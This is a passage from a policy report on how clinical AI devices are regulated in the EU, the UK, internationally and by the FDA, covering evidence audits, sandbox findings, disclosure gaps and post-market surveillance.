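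Heavy regulation can also harm patients by keeping useful products from them. The Council's report describes shortages and withdrawals of critical devices after the current device laws took effect, and these led the EU to extend the transition periods several times. But these problems arose under device law, before the AI Act's duties for devices began, and the reform addresses them separately. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's main European association, welcomes measures like certificates without an expiry date and simpler handling of changes, neither of which depends on taking devices out of the AI Act.

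### The case against

Health Action International's paper opposes Parliament's March amendments, but its arguments apply equally to the Commission's proposal. It objects that devices would still be classed as high-risk, while nearly all the duties attached to that label would no longer apply to them. The replacement duties would depend on later Commission rules and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover.

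The group also argues that safeguards must apply now because AI is already in use. The postponement has weakened this argument, since the duties will not apply before August 2028 even without the reform. But if the reform passes in 2027 and the replacement rules take until 2030, there would be a gap of about two years after that date in which companies could sell new AI devices without any specific legal duty to check their training data for bias.

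When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B in the Omnibus, they required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law and make them apply by 2 August 2028, to avoid a legal gap. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection about timing. It may be difficult to agree on, because some governments already question how many powers the reform would give the Commission to change requirements by itself.

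A deadline would not solve the problem for hospitals, because the requirements that the Commission has to copy into machinery law apply to manufacturers and leave out the AI Act's duties on deployers. If lawmakers followed the same model for medical devices, hospitals would lose their duties to train staff, oversee the system and monitor it. Health Action International cites the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which warns that without duties on deployers and on AI literacy, professionals might lack the support they need to use AI safely. This objection is convincing because many of the sepsis alarm's possible failures, such as nurses silencing it, would happen on the ward.

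The move could also exempt some medical chatbots from the AI Act's usual requirement that companies make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. As the Act now stands, that duty would no longer apply to high-risk devices in Section B, but it would still apply to Class I devices, which are not high-risk. A chatbot that gave simple advice might therefore have to identify itself as AI while one that advised on chest pain did not, unless device law added the duty back.

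TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, agrees with Health Action International. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from September, it warned against taking devices out of the AI Act under cover of the wider reform. In December it added that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so they, like manufacturers, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

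The two sides' goals are closer than their statements suggest. Industry says it wants the same level of protection in one law, and its opponents mainly doubt that device law would preserve it. If device law took over every duty, companies would still do most of the same work and would save mainly on overlapping standards, paperwork and designations. Very large savings would suggest that some duties had been dropped. It would be safer for lawmakers to write the AI requirements, including those for hospitals, into device law first and move devices to Section B only once those requirements apply.

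## What do the United Kingdom and international bodies require or advise?

British law lets companies sell much of their clinical AI without an independent check. In September 2026 a national commission recommended closer supervision. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations the next month, but it still has to turn them into rules. International bodies such as the World Health Organization can only advise.

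### British device law

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which come from directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. As in the EU and the United States, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Documentation assistants are not devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

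Most medical software in Great Britain falls into Class I, the lowest risk class, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The manufacturer of a Class I product itself declares that it has met the rules and registers the product with the MHRA. Software that calculates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack would usually be in this class, but in the EU a notified body would have to check it. The sepsis alarm monitors vital signs, so it would probably need a check by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body.

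Great Britain will also accept devices with the EU's CE mark until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type of device, and most manufacturers rely on that mark, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor their devices more actively after sale.

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations to update this system. They would ban misleading claims about a device and allow change control plans similar to the American ones. Devices already authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia could enter the British market more quickly. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*, the regulations are expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, with the route for foreign authorisations following in 2028. If that route covers devices the FDA cleared by comparison with a predicate, the weaknesses of that comparison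 will also affect British authorisations.

The draft would leave most software in Class I. An approved body has to agree to a change control plan, but Class I software has no approved body, so this safeguard would not apply to most products.

### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies and regulators test products and the rules for them without affecting patients' care. Four companies completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of SmartGuideline, a language-model tool that looks up national clinical guidelines before it answers. SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations (invented statements) when answering 436 medical questions, while a baseline model produced 23.

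That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the tool never hallucinates. If the true rate were 7 in 1,000, a test of 436 questions would still find no hallucinations about 5% of the time. Doctors may also ask harder or vaguer questions than the testers did.

Another pilot project monitored an AI product at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one relied on it too much. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience contributed, and testing the software alone would not reveal any of these factors.

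The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase of its AI Airlock sandbox, which ended in March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the documentation assistant TORTUS went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails, and still did so in 20% with them.

This is awkward for a law based on intended purpose. A company can keep its product outside device law by truthfully saying that it is intended only to summarise, even if the underlying model sometimes adds a suggestion that would make the product a device. A disclaimer doesn't stop the model from adding such suggestions. A weight-loss product in the same phase raised a related problem because each of its features looked harmless, but workshop participants thought that together they made it seem more like a medical device than a wellness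 app.

TORTUS also showed that results from virtual tests may not hold in real use. One of its safeguards blocks attempts to manipulate the model with hostile instructions. The safeguard greatly reduced how often the tool strayed from its purpose in virtual tests, but it made no significant difference in real use because real users were not trying to manipulate the model.

Companies often name human review as a safety measure. Participants in the workshops expected users to check less carefully as a product proved reliable, making its remaining errors more likely to be missed. MHRA suggests watching for this through indirect signs, such as how long clinicians spend reviewing each output and how much they edit it.

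These findings come from a few companies that volunteered, and each explored its own product. They are good evidence that such problems exist, but not of how common they are.

### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent group of experts, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to advise it on new rules. The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. The press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), highlights five changes:

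- **Staged authorisation.** New models would start under close supervision and tight limits, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation by performing well in real use.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Checks would continue for as long as a device is in use.
- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up a specific AI device and see its safety record, including adverse incidents.
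- **Informing patients.** Patients could expect to know when AI is used in their care, with the amount of information in proportion to the use.
- **Stronger powers.** The MHRA could act more forcefully against systems that fall short.

Staged authorisation is the boldest of these. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs write that regulation should keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". Yet the first stage would admit products because their readiness is unknown. That can be reasonable, since some failures only appear on a real ward, but it depends on good supervision. The Commission suggests running this stage with health care providers that can show they are prepared for AI.

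The first stage may also need to be long. Suppose the MHRA wanted to know the sepsis model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and the true figure was about 80%. The number of sepsis cases needed would be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Sepsis occurred in 3.8% of admissions in the earlier example, so this would take about 6,500 admissions. Patients outside the largest ethnic group had only a fifth of the cases, so measuring sensitivity equally well for them would take more than 32,000. Several hospitals would have to take part, or the model would remain in provisional use for years.

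A public database would help a hospital choose between two products, but incident counts are hard to interpret. A widely used product will collect more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer, and a hospital that looks carefully for errors will report more of them. The database would need to show how often each device is used. It would also need more reports, because the Airlock pilot found that manufacturers and users don't report enough through the existing schemes.

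According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants manufacturers to report on performance more regularly and to face fines if they break the law. It also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Hospitals would get a toolbox for judging whether they are ready to use a product.

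The Commission also points out that companies self-declare many AI products as Class I, so regulators know little about their risks, and that some of these products may need more than self-registration. This may be its most important observation, because staged authorisation achieves little if a company can avoid authorisation. The draft regulations from May do not solve this problem.

### The government's response

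MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), issued on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the MHRA opened applications alongside the response for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices after sale.

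Carrying out the recommendations would be harder than accepting them. New fines would probably need legislation, and continuous monitoring needs staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that was the Commission's research partner, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale now needed.

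Most published reactions were favourable. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) also says that HSSIB has begun investigating the use of documentation assistants in hospitals. The chief executive of Newton's Tree called the emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right", but the company monitors AI for NHS hospitals, so it would gain from a rule requiring monitoring.

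ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can become superficial. A doctor may remain responsible on paper for a decision that the software has in practice already settled. The Airlock's findings on over-reliance support this warning.

### How strong is the evidence behind the recommendations?

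The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Sixty-one percent thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done on monitoring after sale.

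The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the 73% doesn't have the margin of error of about 3 percentage points that it would have in a random sample. People who are content with a regulator seldom take the time to say so. Among patients and the public, 77% called the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. The overall figure therefore also depends on how many people from each group responded, and a campaign by either side could have changed it.

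A call for evidence is useful for collecting problems and arguments, including ones officials had not thought of, and for showing where opposing groups agree. Respondents from every group supported significant reform, and they broadly agreed that it is unclear who is responsible when AI causes harm. This agreement across groups is more persuasive than the 73% figure.

At the Health Foundation's workshops in March and April 2026, 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI over several sessions. They made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight critical. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and no group to receive worse care because of AI.

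The workshops involved 78 people, too few to estimate what share of the country holds a view, and none took place in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The choice of experts and examples can also influence the discussion. But unlike a poll of people who have barely considered a subject, workshops can show what people think, and why, once they have had time to learn about it. The Commission also used nationally representative polling, which is better for estimating percentages. In that polling, support for every use of AI fell when people were asked about using it without human oversight.

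None of this research tests whether the recommendations would work. For instance, the public strongly wants human oversight, but the Airlock suggests that oversight weakens as users come to trust a product. Requiring only that a human approve each output would therefore satisfy the public's stated wish but might not improve safety.

### International principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from places including the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and China. In January 2025 it published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, developing an earlier set that the American, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. In short, they ask manufacturers to:

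1. understand the device's intended use and involve experts from several fields throughout its life;
2. follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security;
3. evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data and test data independent;
5. choose reference standards that suit the purpose;
6. fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use;
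7. assess how people and the AI perform together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear, essential information;
10. monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

These principles go further than a reporting guideline because they concern what the manufacturer does. The sepsis team broke the third principle when it tested its model only on patients with a lactate result. To follow the seventh, the team would need to study whether nurses respond to the alarm. But the principles set no thresholds, so a manufacturer could argue that almost any dataset is representative enough.

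The international guidance is not binding, but it can affect the law indirectly because the regulators who write it also write or interpret the rules in their own countries. Hogan Lovells notes that the British draft regulations closely follow the wider framework for devices from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

The World Health Organization set out six broader principles in 2021: protect people's autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. In 2023 it added advice for regulators on topics such as documentation, validation and data quality.

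The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, first published in January 2024, covers models that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce varied outputs. Its more than 40 recommendations divide responsibility among the company that develops the general model, the one that adapts it for health care, and the hospital or other body that deploys it. The guidance says developers should involve patients and clinicians from the start and design models for well-defined tasks. It says governments should assign an agency to assess and approve models for health care. For models in use on a large scale, governments should require independent audits and publish the results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

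This would cover the general chatbots that usually fall outside American and British device law. The organisation cannot make any government adopt its advice. The guidance may matter most in countries that have no device regulator with AI expertise and need a starting point.

### South Korea and China

South Korea and China both belong to the IMDRF, but their binding rules differ considerably. South Korea has a separate law for digital products, the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025. It covers software devices and creates a category for health-support products that do not qualify as devices, which companies can register voluntarily. In January 2025 the Korean regulator also issued guidance on approving generative AI devices, 19 months before the FDA published its discussion paper on the subject. Since January 2026, a general AI law has added duties such as risk management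 and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices.

China applies its ordinary device law strictly. Under classification principles from 2021, software that helps doctors make decisions belongs in Class III, the highest class, if its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. Software that only processes data or takes measurements belongs in Class II. A new decision-support tool that a company could register by itself in Great Britain might therefore need approval from the national regulator in China.

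China also restricts what doctors and hospitals may do with AI. Its 2022 rules on online care forbid AI software from treating patients in a doctor's place and prohibit the automatic generation of prescriptions. By contrast, the FDA's discussion paper treats a system that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat on its own as one a regulator might someday authorise. The Chinese rule is much easier to enforce than a requirement for "meaningful" oversight, but it would exclude a system that prescribed more safely than doctors do.

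## What evidence stands behind authorised devices?

For most authorised AI devices, the public can find little evidence beyond tests on stored scans or records, and sometimes not even that. Hardly any public records show whether patients did better because of a device. Regulators also see confidential files, so a test missing from a public summary may still have been done. But hospitals and patients can see only what is made public, which is usually less in Europe than in the United States.

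### What the FDA's summaries contain

When the FDA authorises a device, it normally publishes a summary of the evidence. For a 510(k) clearance, the company writes that summary itself. Researchers have audited these documents several times, most recently in August 2026.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles. Software found terms such as "bias" and "repeatability", and the researchers then judged whether each passage contained real evidence or only a passing mention. They dropped 586 summaries for having nothing relevant and calculated their percentages from the other 519. The last column below uses all 1,105 instead, assuming the dropped summaries contained nothing relevant.

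| Principle | Share of the 519 summaries | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary covered all six principles. Of the 519 that were kept, 128 had no evidence for any of them, which is odd because the other 586 were dropped for that reason. Counting both groups, about 65% of all the summaries had no evidence for any principle.

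The audit applied lenient criteria, counting a repeatability test as evidence of robustness and a comparison of accuracy between patient groups as evidence of fairness, whatever the comparison found. However, the FDA does not require companies to follow FUTURE-AI, and they had no particular reason to organise their summaries around it. Karim Lekadir, who led FUTURE-AI, co-wrote the audit, which recommends that future summaries include a section built on similar principles. Some gaps also matter more than others. Researchers still disagree about how to validate a model's explanations, so a hospital could reasonably worry more about a missing external test than a missing explanation such as a heat map.

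Mehta and colleagues (2025) scored 1,012 summaries of devices authorised up to December 2024 on a 17-point transparency scale. The average was 3.3 points, according to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and 6% reported the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a positive result is correct. About 28% reported the results of a safety assessment, and 6% listed any potential risk to health. More than half did not give a sample size.

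Among summaries that reported a sample size, the median was 300 participants. Suppose a study of that size included 60 people with the disease and the software detected 48 of them. Its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. If only 12 of the 60 came from minority ethnic groups, the study could hardly show whether the software worked as well for them, even if the company published every result.

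### How many devices have gone through a prospective study?

Companies can test software on stored scans or records quickly and cheaply. A prospective study, which collects data on new patients during their care, can also reveal that blood results arrive late or that staff ignore the software's alarms.

Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found them for 34 devices. Of these 34, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and a quarter of the trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

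The paper's title states that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", which is too strong. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial numbers mainly through the FDA's pages for each device, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. They probably missed MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described in the first section, which began after the FDA had cleared Transpara, the device it tested. They also acknowledge that their count may miss studies that manufacturers never made public.

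Earlier audits counted the studies described in the public record, whether registered or not. For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 903 devices. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 authorisations, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports their figures.

| Audit | Devices | With a prospective study | With a randomised trial |
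|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (6%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 (8%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 148 (28%) | 22 (4.2%) |

The smallest audit found by far the most prospective studies. The researchers must have defined or looked for prospective studies differently. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, for example, may have counted evidence published outside the summaries. New devices cannot explain the difference, because all three audits used the FDA's list, and the longer versions should include nearly all of the 521 earlier devices. The true share is uncertain, but all three audits found that randomised trials were rare.

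The shortage already existed among devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 126 of 130 such devices had reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data.

Part of the explanation is that most AI devices analyse images, and companies can test such software on hospitals' large archives of scans. AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* reports that radiology accounted for 75% of the 521 authorisations. Abulibdeh and colleagues found a registered trial for 0.3% of radiology devices, compared with 9.5% of cardiovascular devices.

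Abulibdeh and colleagues would require a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards, with outcomes that matter to patients. This makes sense for a sepsis alarm, which is supposed to save lives, but seems excessive for software that measures the volume of an organ. For some devices, 2,000 would be too few. If 20% of sepsis patients died without the alarm, a trial of 2,000 could reliably detect a fall to 15%, but detecting a fall to 18% would take about 12,000.

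### What strong evidence looks like

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. Its result indicates whether primary care staff should refer the patient to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to read the photographs first. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018 after a prospective trial at several sites.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, whose own staff took the photographs. An independent reading centre established who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received. The company had committed in advance to at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the software achieved about 87% and 90%.

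These are good design choices. Testing in ordinary clinics showed whether non-specialist staff could take usable photographs, which stored images from an eye hospital would not have shown. Setting the pass marks beforehand prevented the company from redefining success after seeing the results.

The law did not specifically require such a trial, because the FDA decides what evidence a De Novo device needs. In practice, the FDA asks for more evidence when no doctor checks the output. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* cites Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, two researchers who have worked on FDA-cleared devices. They note that prospective validation has become standard outside radiology for devices that interpret medical images by themselves, whereas tools that assist radiologists rely largely on retrospective tests.

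Even the IDx-DR trial measured accuracy, so it would not count as a test of patient outcomes under the criteria that Abulibdeh and colleagues used. The software saves someone's sight only if that person sees a specialist and gets treatment in time. MASAI came closer to testing outcomes, because it compared how many cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds with and without the software. But Transpara, the software it tested, was already on the market in Europe and the United States, so neither legal system required the trial before allowing its sale.

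### Who took part in the tests?

Device summaries seldom describe the patients. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Earlier summaries did so less often. Salih and colleagues cite a review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in which 3.6% of summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients used for validation. About 82% gave no information on age, and 99% gave none on socioeconomic status.

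Hospitals need to know how well a device works for different groups of patients, as well as who took part in its tests. A summary of the sepsis model from the earlier sections could accurately describe the ethnic mix of the test patients but omit that the model missed a much larger share of cases outside the largest group. Revealing that gap requires separate results for each group, but Lin and colleagues found results by race or ethnicity for only 17 of 691 devices. One device had results by skin tone, which could matter for any software that reads photographs of skin.

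Sex and age are reported somewhat more often. Of the 505 devices for which Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study, 29% had information on sex subgroups and 23% on age subgroups.

The registered trials are not much more informative. Nine of the 34 reported a subgroup analysis, and three reported one by race or ethnicity. Nearly all excluded children, and five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. These exclusions can be reasonable if the company also excludes those patients from the device's intended use. They become dangerous when a doctor uses the device on a pregnant woman in an emergency without knowing that it was not tested on pregnant women.

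### Did disclosure rise after official guidance?

In 2021 the FDA published an action plan for AI devices and, with the Canadian and British regulators, a set of principles for developing them. Both documents encouraged transparency and attention to bias. Lin and colleagues compared 437 devices cleared before 2021 with 254 cleared in 2021 or later.

| Evidence available | Before 2021 | 2021 or later |
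|---|---|---|
| Assessment of bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Testing or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether the study was prospective or retrospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Measures of efficacy | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Disclosure about bias clearly increased from almost nothing, but four in five of the newer devices still had no bias assessment. Publications about newer devices may not have appeared yet, but the fall in safety assessments is harder to explain. One possibility is that the newer group contained more software-only devices, so fewer companies had electrical safety tests to report.

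Salih and colleagues also found mixed trends in the years after the guidance. Among the summaries they analysed, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. They conclude that reporting as a whole did not meaningfully improve, because the odds that a summary covered at least three principles rose by only 2% a year. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 12% to a rise of 19% a year. Over four years, that range runs from a 40% fall in the odds to a doubling, so the data do not rule out a substantial improvement. The calculation also left out the 586 dropped summaries, so it would have missed any fall in the share of summaries with nothing relevant.

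This evidence doesn't show that the guidance caused the rise in disclosure about bias. The comparison has no control group. Around 2021, researchers and journalists were also paying more attention to biased algorithms, hospitals may have started asking about them, and the mix of products was changing. Combining all devices from 1995 to 2020 into one group also hides whether disclosure was already rising. Anyone who attributes the increase in bias assessments to the guidance would also have to explain why it didn't cause the fall in safety assessments.

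A better study would plot disclosure year by year and look for a change in the trend after the guidance. It could also compare AI devices with similar devices without AI. If summaries for both started reporting results by sex and race at the same time, something other than the AI guidance was probably responsible.

### What the public can see in Europe

Researchers can't repeat these audits in the European Union because most of the documents are not public. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and Class III devices. It adds that the EU's device database recorded whether a product was software but not whether it used AI. The company behind the sepsis alarm would therefore have to publish a summary if the alarm were in Class III, but not if it were in Class IIb.

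European audits instead rely on what companies and researchers choose to publish. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) searched for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked radiology AI products and found it for 36. Only 18 had evidence that addressed a possible effect on care, not just accuracy. A later update covered 173 products and found peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds. This is an improvement, but a single small study of accuracy was enough for a product to count as having evidence.

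*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products but summarised how the algorithm was developed for only seven. For five products it gave the locations of the training data, and for two it named the scanners or other equipment that produced the data. A hospital with an unusual scanner could not have told from the public documentation whether most of these products had been trained on similar images.

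The four products without scientific publications scored lowest. This is partly a result of the scoring method, since papers are one of the main places where companies can disclose such details. Buyers therefore depended on companies' willingness to publish rather than on anything the CE mark required.

Pathology software had been checked even less. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* identified 26 AI products on the European and British markets for reading stained tissue samples. Companies had put 24 of them on the market under older EU rules that did not require an independent notified body to check the evidence. Fewer than half of the 26 had a peer-reviewed clinical validation, so outsiders often couldn't check the evidence either. The newer IVDR requires both a notified body and a public summary for software that helps diagnose cancer, but it gives older products time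 to comply.

### Untested or only unreported?

All these audits measure disclosure rather than testing. Lin and colleagues found a bias assessment in the summaries for 8.7% of devices, but companies may have done others that they did not report. The share of devices assessed could therefore be anywhere from 8.7% to 100%, and the summaries alone cannot narrow that range.

*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often confuse these possibilities. Its authors have developed several FDA-cleared devices and describe "unwritten rules" about what the agency expects. Diab and Lotter, whom Carey quotes, say that in their experience the FDA wants test data from several clinical sites that supplied no training data, and from patients who resemble the intended population. For software that takes measurements from images, they suspect that nearly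 all companies have tested on clinical data, "even if this testing is not reported in the associated Summary".

People who have taken products through the FDA know things that outside auditors don't, so this testimony deserves some weight. But they have worked on a limited number of products and may have an interest in defending the process. Their recommendations suggest they don't consider it strict enough. They want the FDA to stop allowing measurement software to rely on artificial test images alone, and to require prospective studies for devices that interpret radiology images without a doctor.

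Confidential files cannot explain every gap, either. Windecker and colleagues found that 24% of the 903 summaries explicitly stated that no clinical performance study had been done, while another 20% didn't specify. Some companies in the first group may have tested their software on stored scans without calling this a clinical study, but it would be wrong to assume that their files contain an unpublished trial.

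The FDA could settle much of the question by taking a random sample of, say, 100 applications and publishing how often they contained subgroup results, external data or a prospective study that the summary omitted. No such comparison seems to exist. Until one does, the audits clearly show how little outsiders can find out, but they are only weak evidence about how thoroughly companies test their devices.

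Hospitals need to see the evidence behind an authorised device because the FDA does not check whether the device suits a particular hospital. A hospital in a poor city with many elderly patients, for example, needs to know whether anyone tested a sepsis model on people like them. The FDA may have seen the answer, but it can't make the decision for each hospital. Hospitals therefore can't rely on the regulator alone, as airline passengers do when they trust it to have read a plane's safety file. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove poor oversight, but they point out that doctors and patients still can't judge a device for themselves.

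Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that these summaries are among the few regulatory documents that hospitals and patient advocates can routinely read. Their hypothesis, which they say still needs testing, is that a summary can be technically detailed yet give outsiders little useful information. The figures from Lin and colleagues are consistent with this, since five times as many summaries named an electrical or software safety standard as contained an assessment of bias.

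Companies can fairly object to publishing their code or the details of their training methods, which competitors could copy. The case for keeping the number of test sites or a device's sensitivity in women secret seems much weaker. Hospitals especially need to see weak results, even though a company might fear losing sales by publishing them.

Diab and Lotter recommend a mandatory checklist for the summaries and an independent database of test results. Checklists achieved little at journals where nobody compared them with the manuscript. The FDA is in a better position because its reviewers already have the full file and could refuse to clear a device until the summary matched it. Companies that have done the tests should need little extra work to publish the main results. Where tests are missing, hospitals could see from the blank entries which devices to ask about.

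## Are failures noticed once a system is in use?

Regulators usually hear about a device that breaks, but a model that is wrong too often can go unnoticed for years, because finding that kind of failure requires records from many patients and someone willing to analyse them. About a third of US hospitals that use predictive models do not test most of those models on their own patients.

### What manufacturers have to report

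Post-market surveillance is the collection and review of information on a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers must also file reports, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. When a device is found to be defective, the manufacturer normally recalls it, which means correcting or withdrawing it. For software, this may only mean sending out an update. In Europe, manufacturers warn users through field safety notices, which national regulators post online.

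This system suits hardware failures. If a pump's battery overheats, a nurse can notice it, the manufacturer can examine the battery, and other pumps from the same batch probably share the defect.

A model's prediction can be wrong even when the model has not malfunctioned. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that can't be called a malfunction, because the model also implied a 20% chance of being healthy. If the model gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be miscalibrated, but a report about any one of them would not show this.

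The same is true of a model that works worse for some patients. The sepsis model from the earlier sections misses 15% of cases in the hospital's largest ethnic group and 40% in everyone else. If a doctor treats five sepsis patients from the smaller groups in a year, the alarm will miss two of them on average. But even if the model missed only 15% of cases in every group, the chance of two or more misses in five would be about 16%, so the doctor has little reason to suspect the software. Doctors who find an alarm useless may also ignore it, and they have no duty to report that.

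### What the FDA's database contains

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to FDA-cleared AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%, so the two figures can't both be right.

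These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous a device is, for the same reasons that incident counts in Britain's proposed public database would be. Some of the glucose reports described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but the details in neither case suggested that the device was responsible. One injury report involved a false-negative heart scan, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst's mistake. The database therefore can't show how often AI devices harm patients, or whether the AI is at fault when they do.

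### Recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. They counted 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Each event is one recall of one device, so a fault that affected several products is counted several times.

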